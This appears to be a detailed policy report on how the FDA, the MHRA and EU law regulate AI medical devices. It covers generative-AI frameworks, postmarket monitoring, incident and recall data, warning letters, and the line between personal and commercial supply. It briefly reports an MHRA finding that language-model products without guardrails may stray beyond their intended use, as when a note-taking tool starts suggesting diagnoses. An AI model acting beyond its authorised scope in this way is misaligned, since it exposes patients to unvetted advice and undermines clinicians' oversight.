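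Whether monitoring can replace earlier testing depends partly on how rare the failures are. Suppose the lesion app's chat gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 1,000. If clinicians review n conversations at random, their chance of seeing at least one such case is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 26 per cent for 300 conversations and 95 per cent for about 3,000. If customers had 100,000 conversations a month, about 100 people would receive dangerous advice in the first month. Finding the fault before release would take just as many test conversations, but nobody would act on the answers. Monitoring is therefore a better substitute when errors are mild or quickly visible than when they are serious and slow to appear, like a missed melanoma.

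The FDA has made smaller exchanges of this kind before, as with DermaSensor's limited evidence on darker skin. Lenz notes that the agency's existing guidance on benefits and risks allows such exchanges, but that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to make them.

### Files on foundation models, and agents

To address the secrecy of foundation models, the FDA also proposes letting their developers voluntarily submit a confidential file describing a model's design, the sources of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, and the developer's commitments to announce updates. With the developer's permission, a device company could refer to the file in its own application, so that FDA reviewers could read information that the company might never see. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and the device company would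 still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

The proposal's weakness is that it is voluntary. The FDA refers to developers' "limited incentive to disclose" such information. Innolitics thinks a file could help a developer attract medical customers, which seems plausible for a firm that wants that market. A firm that earns nearly all its money elsewhere would have less reason to share details of its training data, even in confidence.

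Agents are generative systems that plan and carry out several steps, often by operating other software. An agent that only schedules appointments may fall outside device law, while one that controls another medical device probably falls within it. Errors accumulate across steps, so an agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes ten steps without a mistake only about 90 per cent of the time, if its errors are independent. The FDA does not propose separate rules for agents, but it would test whether they stop for human approval before doing something irreversible.

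### The replies, and the limits of the FDA's powers

The consultation closed on 19 October 2026. More than 500 comments came in, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and they gave the agency widely differing advice. Patients, healthcare providers and device companies were all among the authors, as Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business federation, broadly supported the grid. It called the two axes "a meaningful conceptual advance" but wanted the FDA to refine them and to exclude software that falls outside the legal definition of a device. It warned that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents both device manufacturers and developers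 of foundation models, who would bear much of the cost of stricter rules.

Monitoring was already divisive. An earlier consultation on how AI devices perform in real use drew more than 100 comments, MedTech Dive reported. Patients asked for stronger reporting after release, and medical groups said manufacturers should be responsible for it. Device companies opposed new requirements for all products and wanted the FDA to use its existing rules. The proposed exchange is harder to agree on because companies would welcome less testing before sale, but many have resisted the monitoring meant to make up for it.

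The FDA may also lack the power to impose that monitoring. The agency says the paper does not address whether its ideas fit within existing law. Lenz thinks that the proposals for testing before sale do, but that those for control after sale may need new authority. For example, the FDA's quality management regulation requires a company to verify a released device again when it changes the design, but a generative device can drift without any design change. The FDA could amend its own regulation, but new statutory powers would have to come from Congress. If the agency relaxed its premarket requirements before it had those powers, patients would bear the added uncertainty without the protection meant to accompany it.

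### Britain's provisional licence

A British commission has proposed a similar exchange, but would limit who uses the product while its performance is uncertain. In September 2025 the MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, chaired by a hospital doctor and a general practitioner. Its report, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, appeared on 10 September 2026.

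The Commission wants the MHRA to authorise new AI models in stages. A government press release, *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, compares the first stage to a learner driver's L-plates. A new model would go into use under close supervision and tight guardrails, and its maker would have to show that it was safe and worked well before getting fuller authorisation. According to the news site HTN, the first users could be healthcare providers that had shown they were ready for AI.

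This scheme exposes fewer patients to an early fault than monitoring a product already on general sale, and somebody is looking for the fault. However, the providers that qualify are likely to be well staffed, and a model that works there may do worse in a small clinic. The scheme would also be hard to apply to the consumer version of the lesion app, because its users are at home with no clinician to supervise the model.

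The Commission also asks for regular reports on how AI devices perform and for a clear way to authorise changes in advance, as the FDA does with its plans. The Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* lists continuous monitoring throughout a device's life, public access to safety information and tougher powers to protect patients among the Commission's main recommendations. None of this is law yet, and the government and the MHRA still have to decide what to adopt.

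Some of the Commission's evidence came from the AI Airlock, a programme in which the MHRA works through regulatory problems with companies and outside experts. For its second phase, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026, the agency chose seven products from 51 applications. One was Tortus, which turns a consultation into notes. The agency wanted to know when such a tool starts to influence diagnosis. Another, from Numan, supports people losing weight, and the agency looked at which features or claims would make it a medical device.

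MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) found that users may check an AI system's answers less carefully when it is consistently accurate and they grow familiar with it. Under both countries' plans, supervision could therefore weaken during the period meant to test a model. The FDA's grid has the same weakness because it treats software that acts under a clinician's supervision as less risky than software that acts alone.

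The Airlock also found that products built on language models may go beyond their intended purpose if they lack active guardrails. For example, a note-taking tool could start suggesting diagnoses even though its maker never intended it to. A change control plan would not cover this, because it lists only the changes the maker plans to make.

After the Airlock, the MHRA also wants the thresholds that trigger action to be clinically meaningful as well as statistically detectable. If the lesion app's specificity fell from 80 to 79.5 per cent over 100,000 harmless lesions, the change would be statistically significant but would hardly matter. A fall in sensitivity from 90 to 80 per cent would be serious if real, but in a sample of 20 cancers it could easily be chance.

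This evidence is limited because the MHRA selected a small number of willing companies and examined some of the products only in simulations. The findings show where existing rules fit badly, but not how often things go wrong. An outside evaluation found that participants were satisfied with the programme, and their most consistent request was for clearer guidance. The report particularly recommends guidance on change control plans.

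Staged authorisation would also need staff, because under the Commission's scheme the MHRA would have to assess a new model at least twice and monitor its performance in between. *Regulating AI in healthcare*, an article from the BMJ Group, questions whether regulatory capacity can keep pace as the National Health Service moves from small pilots to using AI across the whole system.

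## Monitoring and enforcement after release

Proposals to accept more uncertainty before a device is sold rely on somebody noticing if it goes wrong afterwards. At present this depends mostly on manufacturers, who must collect complaints about their own products and report the serious ones. Regulators can then inspect a company, press it to correct the fault and, if it refuses, take it to court.

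### What a company must do once its device is on sale

Suppose a customer tells the lesion app's company that a dermatologist has found melanoma in a mole the app labelled "not suspicious". In the United States, the company must record the complaint and decide whether to report it to the FDA. Reportable events include deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*). User error can be a factor in a reportable event, so the company could not dismiss the complaint just because the photograph was blurred.

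American hospitals must also report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days. Individual doctors and patients may report problems but do not have to.

Manufacturers have less time to report serious incidents in Europe. British guidance used to allow 30 days for most of them, but new rules brought Great Britain's deadlines into line with the EU's on 16 June 2025.

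| Event the manufacturer learns of | United States | EU and Great Britain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death | 30 days | 10 days |
| Serious injury | 30 days | 15 days, or 10 if the harm was unanticipated |
| Malfunction that could cause death or serious injury | 30 days | 15 days |
| Serious threat to public health | 5 working days, if the company must act to prevent substantial harm | 2 days |

European manufacturers must also actively collect data on how their devices perform in use. They must write a safety report every year for devices in Classes IIb and III, and at least every two years for Class IIa. They must tell the authorities about any statistically significant rise in minor incidents. The British rules of June 2025 impose similar duties, including on devices sold in Britain with a CE mark. Under Section 522 of the statute, the FDA can order a manufacturer to study a device after release.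 Without such an order, performance monitoring is not mandatory for most AI devices, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2026).

If a company corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health, it must tell the FDA within ten working days. The FDA calls both corrections and removals recalls, so a recall of AI software may only involve customers installing an update. In the EU and Britain, the company sends its customers a field safety notice explaining the problem and what to do about it.

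FDA investigators can also inspect the company's quality management system and give the company a list of their observations. In Europe, notified bodies do much of this work through regular audits.

### Why a wrong answer may produce no report

These reporting systems were designed for hardware failures, such as a dead pacemaker battery, which have a date and an obvious cause. When a skin-lesion model misses a melanoma, the failure has no clear date or obvious cause, and it may look like the mistake of the doctor who relied on the model.

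A single missed diagnosis may not be a malfunction. A model with a sensitivity of 90 per cent misses one cancer in ten when it works as described. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80 per cent chance of having a disease, when only 30 of them have it. The device greatly overestimates the group's risk, but nobody could establish that from one patient's result.

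Gradual drift is even harder to report. Suppose a change in phone cameras lowers the lesion model's sensitivity from 90 to 80 per cent. Among 200 referred patients with cancer, it would miss 40 instead of 20. The 20 additional patients would look like the other 20, so somebody would have to count the misses across the whole group to find the problem.

Users may also have no reason to complain. If emergency department doctors find a triage program useless, they may ignore it, and neither they nor the manufacturer is likely to file a report.

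### AI in the FDA's adverse-event database

The FDA collects adverse event reports in a public database called MAUDE. Babic and colleagues matched 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to 823 AI devices. Two products accounted for 594 of the reports: a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor sold to consumers. These were not necessarily the most dangerous devices, because the database does not record how often people use a device, and a conscientious manufacturer may file more reports than a careless one.

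About 91 per cent of the reports described malfunctions. Only two recorded deaths, both of people who used the glucose monitor, and the relatives who reported them did not attribute either death to the device. Another report, classified as an injury, described a heart-scan analysis that missed a patient's disease. The manufacturer later found that one of its human analysts had made the mistake.

None of the 943 reports included the location of the event, and 32 per cent had no date, compared with 22 per cent of reports on medical devices in general. Without the location, nobody can check whether a model is failing at one hospital whose patients differ from those in its training data.

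In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) studied 691 devices and found 489 reports, which covered only 36 of the devices. The reports described 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. The two teams used different lists of devices and matched them to reports differently, so their totals are not directly comparable. Neither study can show how often AI harms patients. *From model failure to system harm*, a review of the evidence, also concludes that such reports give no reliable estimate of how often this happens.

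A sinus surgery system called TruDi shows how hard the reports are to interpret. It helps surgeons see where their instruments are inside a patient's head. The FDA received eight unconfirmed reports about TruDi in the system's first three years or so on the market, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. After the manufacturer added a machine-learning algorithm in 2021, the agency received at least 100. Most were about wrong information on where instruments were, according to Babel, a news site that summarised the Reuters investigation. Two patients who had strokes have sued. The system's current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong.

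The increase is large enough to justify an investigation, but the counts cannot establish that the algorithm caused it, because they cover periods of different lengths and omit the number of operations surgeons performed with the system in each.

The database also omits events that companies did report. A study in the BMJ examined summary reports, in which a manufacturer combines several events. According to *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026), the FDA said in 2019 that it had ended one such programme, but it continued to allow the practice through exemptions it never made public. The study found that about 11 per cent of the reports wrongly stated that they contained only one event, which left nearly 12,000 events uncounted. It covered all kinds of devices, not just AI.

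### Recalls and missing clinical studies

Recalls are better documented, because the FDA publishes the reason for each one. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the agency's recall database in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3 per cent, in 182 recall events. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of these events.

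About 43 per cent of the recall events came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices. Among all the AI devices, recalled or not, an estimated 3.4 per cent had a recall within one year and 8.2 per cent within five.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) after the researchers adjusted for specialty, clearance period and company type. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press companies to launch too soon. But large companies may also have more employees looking for faults, or sell to more hospitals, whose staff then find more of them.

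The study cannot show that validation prevents recalls. The researchers relied on public summaries, which may omit tests a company ran, and could not count faults that companies fixed through ordinary updates without declaring a recall. A recall also requires someone to find a problem and act on it, so a poorly monitored device could have no recalls. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

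A later study found a weaker link. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed the 903 devices whose public summaries Windecker and colleagues had examined. Companies had recalled 43 of them:

| Clinical study in the public summary | Devices | Recalled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Summary states that there was none | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
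| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

After adjustment for other device features, devices with no information had an estimated recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with a reported study. The 95 per cent credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference.

The type of product mattered more. Companies had recalled 12 per cent of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2 per cent of standalone programs. Some recalls of "AI devices" have little to do with AI. Lin and colleagues list recalls for a cracked probe handle and for scanner grease that left marks on images of the head. Software problems accounted for 85 of their 113 recalls, but many of these were ordinary faults, such as lost scans or software that would not start promptly. Recall counts are therefore a poor measure of how often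 trained models produce wrong results.

### From a letter to a court order

The FDA usually begins enforcement informally. In 2013, for example, it wrote to the maker of uChek, a phone app that read urine test strips, to ask why the product had no clearance. If a company does not resolve a serious problem, the agency may publish a warning letter, which generally gives the company 15 working days to explain how it will fix the problem. The letter imposes no fine, but customers and investors can read it, and other federal agencies may consider it when they award contracts.

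The FDA can also refuse to let a foreign company's products into the country, or ask a court to order their seizure. Both measures work better against physical equipment than against downloadable apps. For software, a court order to stop selling the product (an injunction) is likely to be more useful. Congress set civil penalties at up to $15,000 for each violation and $1 million for each proceeding, and adjustments for inflation have more than doubled both limits. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges, and for lesser offences they do not have to prove intent.

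In the EU, national authorities can order a manufacturer to correct a device, withdraw it from sale or recall it from users. A notified body can suspend or cancel the device's certificate. Each member state sets its own penalties under the MDR. In Britain, the MHRA can issue notices that require a company to comply with the rules, suspend supply or recall a product. It can also prosecute.

The AI Act will add fines for breaches of its high-risk duties once those duties apply to devices in August 2028. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. If the lesion app's company had a turnover of €2 million, its maximum fine would be €60,000, which would probably hurt it less than losing the right to sell the app.

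### WHOOP's blood-pressure feature

WHOOP sells a fitness band, and in 2025 it offered a feature that estimated users' blood pressure each day. According to SGB Media, the company trained its model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members and checked the results against clinical readings. It did not seek FDA authorisation because it regarded the feature as a wellness product.

The FDA met with WHOOP twice in May 2025 and sent it a warning letter on 14 July (*WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755*, 2025). The agency argued that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, even if the maker never mentions diagnosis. It had already cleared other monitors as devices although their labels mentioned neither condition. The FDA also cited the app's design, which displayed the reading on a green, yellow and orange gauge.

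WHOOP's disclaimers did not persuade the FDA, which had evidence that people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension. The agency added that the feature would not qualify under its wellness policy anyway, because a falsely low reading could delay treatment and lead to a stroke. It objected to the company selling the feature without authorisation, but did not say that the readings were inaccurate.

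Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported that WHOOP had refused to disable the feature. Soon after the letter, the FDA told the public not to use unauthorised blood pressure devices, according to Covington's *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2025). Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025), in *Blood Pressure Rising*, called the agency's approach aggressive and pointed out that less than a month earlier the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy, had said he wanted all Americans to use wearables.

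The FDA relaxed its wellness guidance in January 2026 and closed the case on 17 June. In the FDA's *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2026), the official who had signed the warning wrote that the agency did not intend to enforce device requirements for the feature "as modified". She cited the new guidance and changes to the product and its labelling. She did not describe the changes, so outsiders cannot tell from the letter how much WHOOP conceded and how much it gained from the new policy. A falsely low reading could still mislead someone with hypertension.

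### Exer Labs and later letters

Exer Labs marketed its Exer Scan software as equipment that measures exercise during rehabilitation, a category the FDA exempts from 510(k) review. But its website invited customers to "Use Clinical AI to Diagnose and Treat MSK Disorders" (disorders of the muscles and skeleton) and offered screening for patients with Parkinson's disease. In a warning letter of 10 February, *Exer Labs, Inc. MARCS-CMS 699218* (2025), the FDA said these were new intended uses that the exemption did not cover.

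FDA investigators had inspected the company the previous October and found no established procedures for controlling the product's design or handling complaints. Exer had changed the design after a customer complained about a failed software update, but the FDA said it should also consider whether the fault called for a wider correction. Removing the claims from the website would not have resolved these problems. The company promised new procedures, and the FDA said it would have to inspect again to see whether they worked.

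In August 2025 the FDA sent a similar letter to SeniorLife Technologies, which had registered its app under the same category. The company advertised a five-minute iPad test that tracked a person's gaze to detect early signs of Alzheimer's disease. Its app store pages displayed the FDA's logo and the words "FDA Approved", although the agency had never approved the app. According to the FDA's *SeniorLife Technologies, Inc. MARCS-CMS 707021* (2025), the president and co-founder acknowledged that the company had no written procedure for reporting incidents. A lack of reports about such an app would therefore not be evidence that it was safe.

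Companies with authorised products also receive warning letters. In February 2026, *FDA cites companies for CGMP, marketing authorization, and clinical trial violations* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that the FDA had sent one to Beta Bionics, which makes software that calculates insulin doses. The FDA cited violations of its rules on manufacturing and incident reporting.

### What enforcement discretion leaves open

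WHOOP may now sell its feature without interference from the FDA, but the agency has not authorised it or ruled that it is not a device. The closing letter covers only the modified version, so WHOOP could need new assurance from the FDA if it changes the feature again. The FDA could also change its policy, as it did in January 2026.

The FDA's discretion does not prevent customers from suing under state law or European regulators from applying their own rules. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, can act against misleading health claims whether or not the FDA considers a product a device. In 2015 it took action against the sellers of two phone apps, MelApp and Mole Detective, for claiming without adequate evidence that the apps could assess the risk of melanoma from photographs. The lesion app's company could face the same charge.

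The FDA also learns less about a product when it chooses not to enforce its requirements. Its wellness policy extends this discretion to various duties after sale, which makes a formal record of the product's failures less likely.

A company that has not heard from the FDA is in a weaker position than WHOOP. If the programmer sold the lesion app for two years without receiving a letter, they would still have no published policy to rely on, and the agency could object at any time.

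### Regulators' capacity and targeted monitoring

The FDA sends few warning letters for the size of the market. By mid-May 2026, it had published 14 letters from the first quarter of the year about medical devices of all kinds, according to Covington's *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2026). The agency's expertise in AI has also shrunk. Insiders said that 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one FDA division had left or lost their jobs, Tom's Hardware reported, drawing on the Reuters investigation.

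European regulators have trouble gathering evidence about AI incidents. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes a search for such incidents in several countries' records. The researchers had to adapt their searches to each database and screen many results by hand, partly because standard device names do not show whether a device uses AI. The EU's shared database for incident reports was not yet in use when they wrote.

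Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* argues that regulators should concentrate on AI devices that are unpredictable and could cause serious harm. The institute, a market-oriented think tank, prefers this to more extensive review before sale, which could delay useful products and still miss faults that appear only later. Manufacturers would periodically retest devices that adapt to new data and test stable ones less and less often. For devices whose design makes their answers vary, hospitals would pool anonymised results in a registry.

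Pooling results from several clinics would help detect the drift that incident reports miss. A clinic that confirms 20 cancers a year would expect the lesion model, at 90 per cent sensitivity, to miss two of them. If sensitivity fell to 80 per cent, the clinic would expect four misses, but a model still at 90 per cent would miss four or more in about 13 per cent of years. Ten such clinics together would expect 40 misses instead of 20, and a model still at 90 per cent would be very unlikely to miss that many by chance.

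The retesting proposal is less convincing as a general remedy. Paragon would let manufacturers reuse the data from their original application, which keeps costs down. Retesting on that data could show that an adaptive model had got worse. But a fixed model would generally give the same answers to the same photographs, even if cameras or patients had changed. A registry would also need to record which "not suspicious" lesions later turned out to be cancer, so hospitals would have to follow up patients whom the model had cleared.

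Paragon wants participation to be voluntary, and expects manufacturers to join because early detection could spare them lawsuits and damage to their reputations. But fear of lawsuits could also discourage a company from helping to record its product's failures. Lee and colleagues suggest a firmer incentive, a clearance that expires unless the company supplies confirmatory data. This would let a product reach patients without a long trial first, but the FDA would need staff to review the data.

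The FDA may also need new powers. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the FDA identify the legal changes it would need to oversee AI devices. Congress has since required the FDA to report on whether it has enough authority to monitor these devices after release, according to the Congressional Research Service. Meanwhile, much of the monitoring falls to hospitals, and the Bipartisan Policy Center warns that many rural and poorly funded hospitals cannot do it.

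## Personal use, professional use and commercial supply

The duties to monitor a medical device, report incidents and submit to inspection fall mainly on the companies that supply it. Someone who writes medical software as a hobby may have none of these duties, but not necessarily for the reasons hobbyists give, which are that the software is free, earns nobody a profit, is for personal use or is only an experiment. Any one of these can be true of a project when the others are not.

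"Free" describes the price, and EU product law covers gifts as well as sales. "Non-profit" describes the supplier. A cancer charity that offered the lesion app to the public every summer could be supplying it commercially even if it never made a profit. "Personal" describes the capacity in which someone uses a product. A nurse uses the app personally when she checks her own back, but not when she checks a patient's. "Experimental" describes the purpose of the work, and research has its own exemptions. If the programmer released the app for free to impress investors, the release would be free and perhaps experimental, but neither personal nor non-profit.

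### When supply counts as commercial

Under the MDR, making a device available means supplying it for distribution, consumption or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity". Placing it on the market means supplying it this way for the first time. The definition expressly includes free products, so a company that gives its lesion app away has the same duties as one that charges €20 for it. The AI Act uses the same test for AI systems. It applies whether the system is supplied as a download, as a physical copy or through the cloud, according to *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*.

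Neither law defines a commercial activity. The 2022 edition of the European Commission's *Blue Guide*, a handbook on EU product rules, describes it as providing goods "in a business related context". Whether a supply is commercial depends on the facts of each case, including how regularly someone supplies the product, what the product is like and what the supplier intends. In principle, charities and hobbyists who supply something only occasionally are not acting commercially. The guide is not legally binding, but it is key to interpreting the rules, according to *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022), a note from the British accountancy body ICAEW.

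A programmer who emails the lesion model to two friends has supplied it occasionally, while one who lists it in an app store offers it continuously to anyone. The guide does not explain which characteristics of a product matter, but a finished app with a brand name and a support address looks more like a business's product than a script that users have to run from a command line. Intentions may be harder to prove. A programmer who gives the app away to build a customer base, or to collect photographs for a later paid version, has a business purpose even though the app earns nothing yet.

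Supply can also begin before anyone has the product. The Blue Guide treats an offer of a finished product, including an advertising campaign, as making it available. A programmer outside Europe comes under the rules if the offer targets people in the EU. European languages, payment options and delivery addresses count towards targeting, but a website being accessible in Europe is not enough. App stores generally let developers choose the countries where an app appears, so the programmer would struggle to argue that a listing in the French store was accidental.

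Charging money is strong but not conclusive evidence of a business. An earlier edition of the guide stated that sales between consumers were generally not commercial. The Commission removed this statement in 2022, which makes it easier to argue that private sellers on online marketplaces are making products available, according to Cooley's *The new blue EU updates key Blue Guide to products laws* (2022). But the guide still includes the sentence about occasional hobbyists, so a single sale between neighbours might fall outside the rules.

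The programmer would not avoid the MDR by instead keeping the model on a server and letting people send in photographs, so that nobody else had a copy. Under Article 6, a device used commercially to provide a remote diagnostic service to people in the EU must comply even if it has not been placed on the market. Here too, the rule covers free services, but only if they are part of a commercial activity.

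### Personal use under the AI Act

The AI Act's explicit exception for personal use is narrower than many summaries suggest. Article 2(10) excludes the "obligations of deployers who are natural persons" using AI systems in a purely personal, non-professional activity. It does not exclude the system itself or its provider's duties.

The Act's definition of a deployer already excludes people who use AI for personal purposes, so Article 2(10) seems to remove duties they never had. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, also find the drafting odd and wonder how a regulation can apply, or not apply, to obligations.

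The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026) define an activity as professional if a person regularly gains an economic benefit from it, or is otherwise acting in a business, trade, occupation or freelance job. A user is exempt from the Act's duties only if the use is both personal and non-professional. Someone who checks a partner's back with the lesion app has no duties under the Act. A massage therapist who uses it to check clients' backs during appointments is probably a deployer, even if the check costs nothing extra.

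The company that supplies the app cannot rely on its customers' exemption. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* discusses the Commission's example of a person who uses facial recognition at home. That person is exempt, but the provider is not, even if it knows that people will use the system only for private purposes. If an app is sold only to individuals for private use, its provider could therefore be the only party with duties under the Act.

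Constantino and van der Linden accept the main reason for the exception, that policing what people do at home would invade their privacy out of proportion to most of the harm it prevented. They compare it to the copyright rule that allows copying for private use. But they point out that private use can affect others, such as guests who do not know that a voice assistant is recording them. The lesion app raises a milder version of the same problem when parents use it to check a child's mole instead of their own, because the child then bears the risk of their trusting it.

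### Building a system for oneself

The exemption in Article 2(10) covers people who use a system, but it may not cover someone who also built it. Under the Act, a provider is anyone, including a private individual, who develops an AI system and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name or trademark. Putting into service means supplying the system for first use to a deployer "or for own use". The programmer who starts checking their own moles with the model may have put it into service and become its provider.

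The wording supports this reading, because the legislators wrote an exception for personal use into the definition of a deployer but not that of a provider. The Commission has also confirmed that own use counts. Its guidelines on prohibited practices give the example of a public authority that develops a scoring system in-house and uses it to predict benefit fraud. They add that an operator who develops a system and uses it is both its provider and its deployer.

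On the other reading, "own use" means use by an organisation or in the course of someone's work. All the Commission's examples of own use involve companies, authorities or other organisations. The guidelines refer readers to the Blue Guide for the meaning of these terms, and a footnote there says that where a product law covers own use, it does not extend to "occasional manufacturing for own use by a private person in a non-commercial context". The Blue Guide is older than the AI Act and was not written with home-made AI in mind, but the Act takes its terms from the same body of product law.

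The second reading also produces more sensible results. Under the first reading, a person could use a shop-bought high-risk system at home without any duties, but would need a quality management system and a technical file to use an identical one they had built. Legislators who wanted to leave private life alone are unlikely to have intended this. Still, the Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

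Even for organisations, it is disputed whether the Act covers systems developed for their own use. The Future of Privacy Forum calls the Commission's inclusion of in-house development a significant extension of the definition and sees a conflict with Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a system goes into service. Apollo Research, a group that studies risks from advanced AI, resolves the conflict in *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) by arguing that the Act does not apply while a developer builds and tests a system, but does once the developer puts it to use, unless the system's sole purpose is scientific research. Apollo still describes the matter as an open question. On this reading, the programmer's training and testing at home would fall outside the Act, and doubt about whether it applies would begin when they relied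 on the model to decide about a mole.

This dispute matters little in practice for medical devices because of the MDR. The lesion model is high-risk under the AI Act only if it needs a notified body under the MDR. The MDR has its own definition of putting into service, which is the stage at which a device "has been made available to the final user" as ready for its intended purpose. If "made available" has its defined meaning here, the supply has to be commercial. Even if the phrase has its ordinary meaning, a person who builds a model and uses it alone has not made it available to anyone else.

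The MDR's treatment of hospitals supports the same reading. A special provision counts devices that a health institution makes and uses itself as put into service. Legislators would hardly have needed this provision if all own use already counted, and they wrote no such provision for private individuals. The Blue Guide defines putting into service more broadly, as the first use by the end user, and lists medical devices among the fields where the concept applies. But it also warns that the meaning may differ in medical device law, and the MDR's own text takes precedence.

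The programmer at home therefore almost certainly needs no assessment under the MDR, so the model is not high-risk on that basis. Even if a court called the programmer a provider, few duties would apply. For example, chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, but the lesion model does not converse, and someone who had built a chatbot would already know it was a machine.

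### What a court did with "purely personal"

EU data-protection law has a similar exception. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity", such as keeping an address book. The Court of Justice interpreted the almost identical exception in the GDPR's predecessor in 2003, in a case about Bodil Lindqvist, a church volunteer in Sweden.

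Lindqvist made some web pages at home to help parishioners prepare for confirmation. The pages described her and 18 colleagues in the parish, with names, hobbies and some telephone numbers, and mentioned that one colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time. She earned nothing from the pages and removed them when she learned that some colleagues objected. Swedish prosecutors still charged her, and a court fined her.

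The Court of Justice held that the exception covered only activities in the course of people's private or family life. This clearly excluded publishing information on the internet, where an indefinite number of people could read it. Lindqvist fell outside the exception because of the size of her audience, even though her purpose was religious and charitable and she had worked on her own computer at home.

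The European Commission briefly took a similar approach to the AI Act. Its *Draft guidelines for stakeholder consultation* (May 2026) gave the example of a person who makes a deep fake of the town's mayor to criticise a local policy and shares it on social media. The draft did not count this as purely personal, because it could affect public debate. The Commission dropped the example from the final version two months later, and now lists deep fakes that individuals share on social media in a personal capacity among the exempt uses. Its web page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* repeats the point. For deployers, the Commission's test is now whether the activity is professional, however many people see the result.

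The two laws have different purposes, which is a reason to treat them differently. Data-protection law protects the people whom the data describe, and each new reader can add to the intrusion, while the deployer's exception in the AI Act mainly keeps regulators out of private life. But both laws use the word "purely", and the court that read it narrowly in Lindqvist's case will also have final authority over how the AI Act is interpreted, so the Commission's final guidelines are no guarantee for a person with a large online audience.

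The comparison with Lindqvist's case does not settle whether the programmer may publish the lesion model. That case concerned an exception for personal activity, whereas the MDR's application depends on commercial activity, and an activity can be neither personal nor commercial. A hobbyist who releases a model to the whole world is no longer acting privately, but is not necessarily doing business. Under the Blue Guide's factors, a large audience is only some evidence of regular supply.

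Data-protection law does apply directly to the photographs. The household exception lets the programmer keep pictures of their own and a friend's moles at home. Posting the friend's pictures in a public dataset would fall outside the exception for the same reason as Lindqvist's pages. If the app sent customers' photographs to a server, the server's operator would have to comply with the GDPR, even though the customers would not.

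### Commercial distribution in the United States

American law uses a narrower phrase, "commercial distribution". MedDeviceGuide's *21 CFR 807 Subpart E* requires anyone who must register with the FDA as a device maker to submit a 510(k) notification at least 90 days before introducing a device into interstate commerce "for commercial distribution". *§ 807.3 Definitions*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, defines the phrase as any distribution of a device for human use that is "held or offered for sale". The exceptions in LegalFix's *§ 807.3* include transfers within one company and devices with an approved exemption for clinical investigation.

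Unlike the European definitions, this one does not mention free supply. It would very likely still cover a company that hands out free samples of a product it also sells. A hobbyist who never asks for money has a better argument for not being covered, because nobody has held or offered the app for sale in the ordinary sense.

However, the statute also contains prohibitions that apply even without a sale. Nobody may introduce an "adulterated" or "misbranded" device into interstate commerce, and nobody who receives such a device in interstate commerce may deliver it to someone else, "for pay or otherwise". Misbranded devices include those with misleading labels or inadequate directions, and those whose makers failed to submit a required 510(k). Adulterated devices include Class III devices that lack a required premarket approval.

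Adulteration is the more serious charge for the hobbyist. If there was no commercial distribution, the hobbyist did not have to submit a 510(k), so the lack of one cannot make the app misbranded. But the consumer version of the lesion app has no predicate, so it is in Class III by default, whatever its price. On a literal reading, a free app could be adulterated as soon as someone downloaded it in another state.

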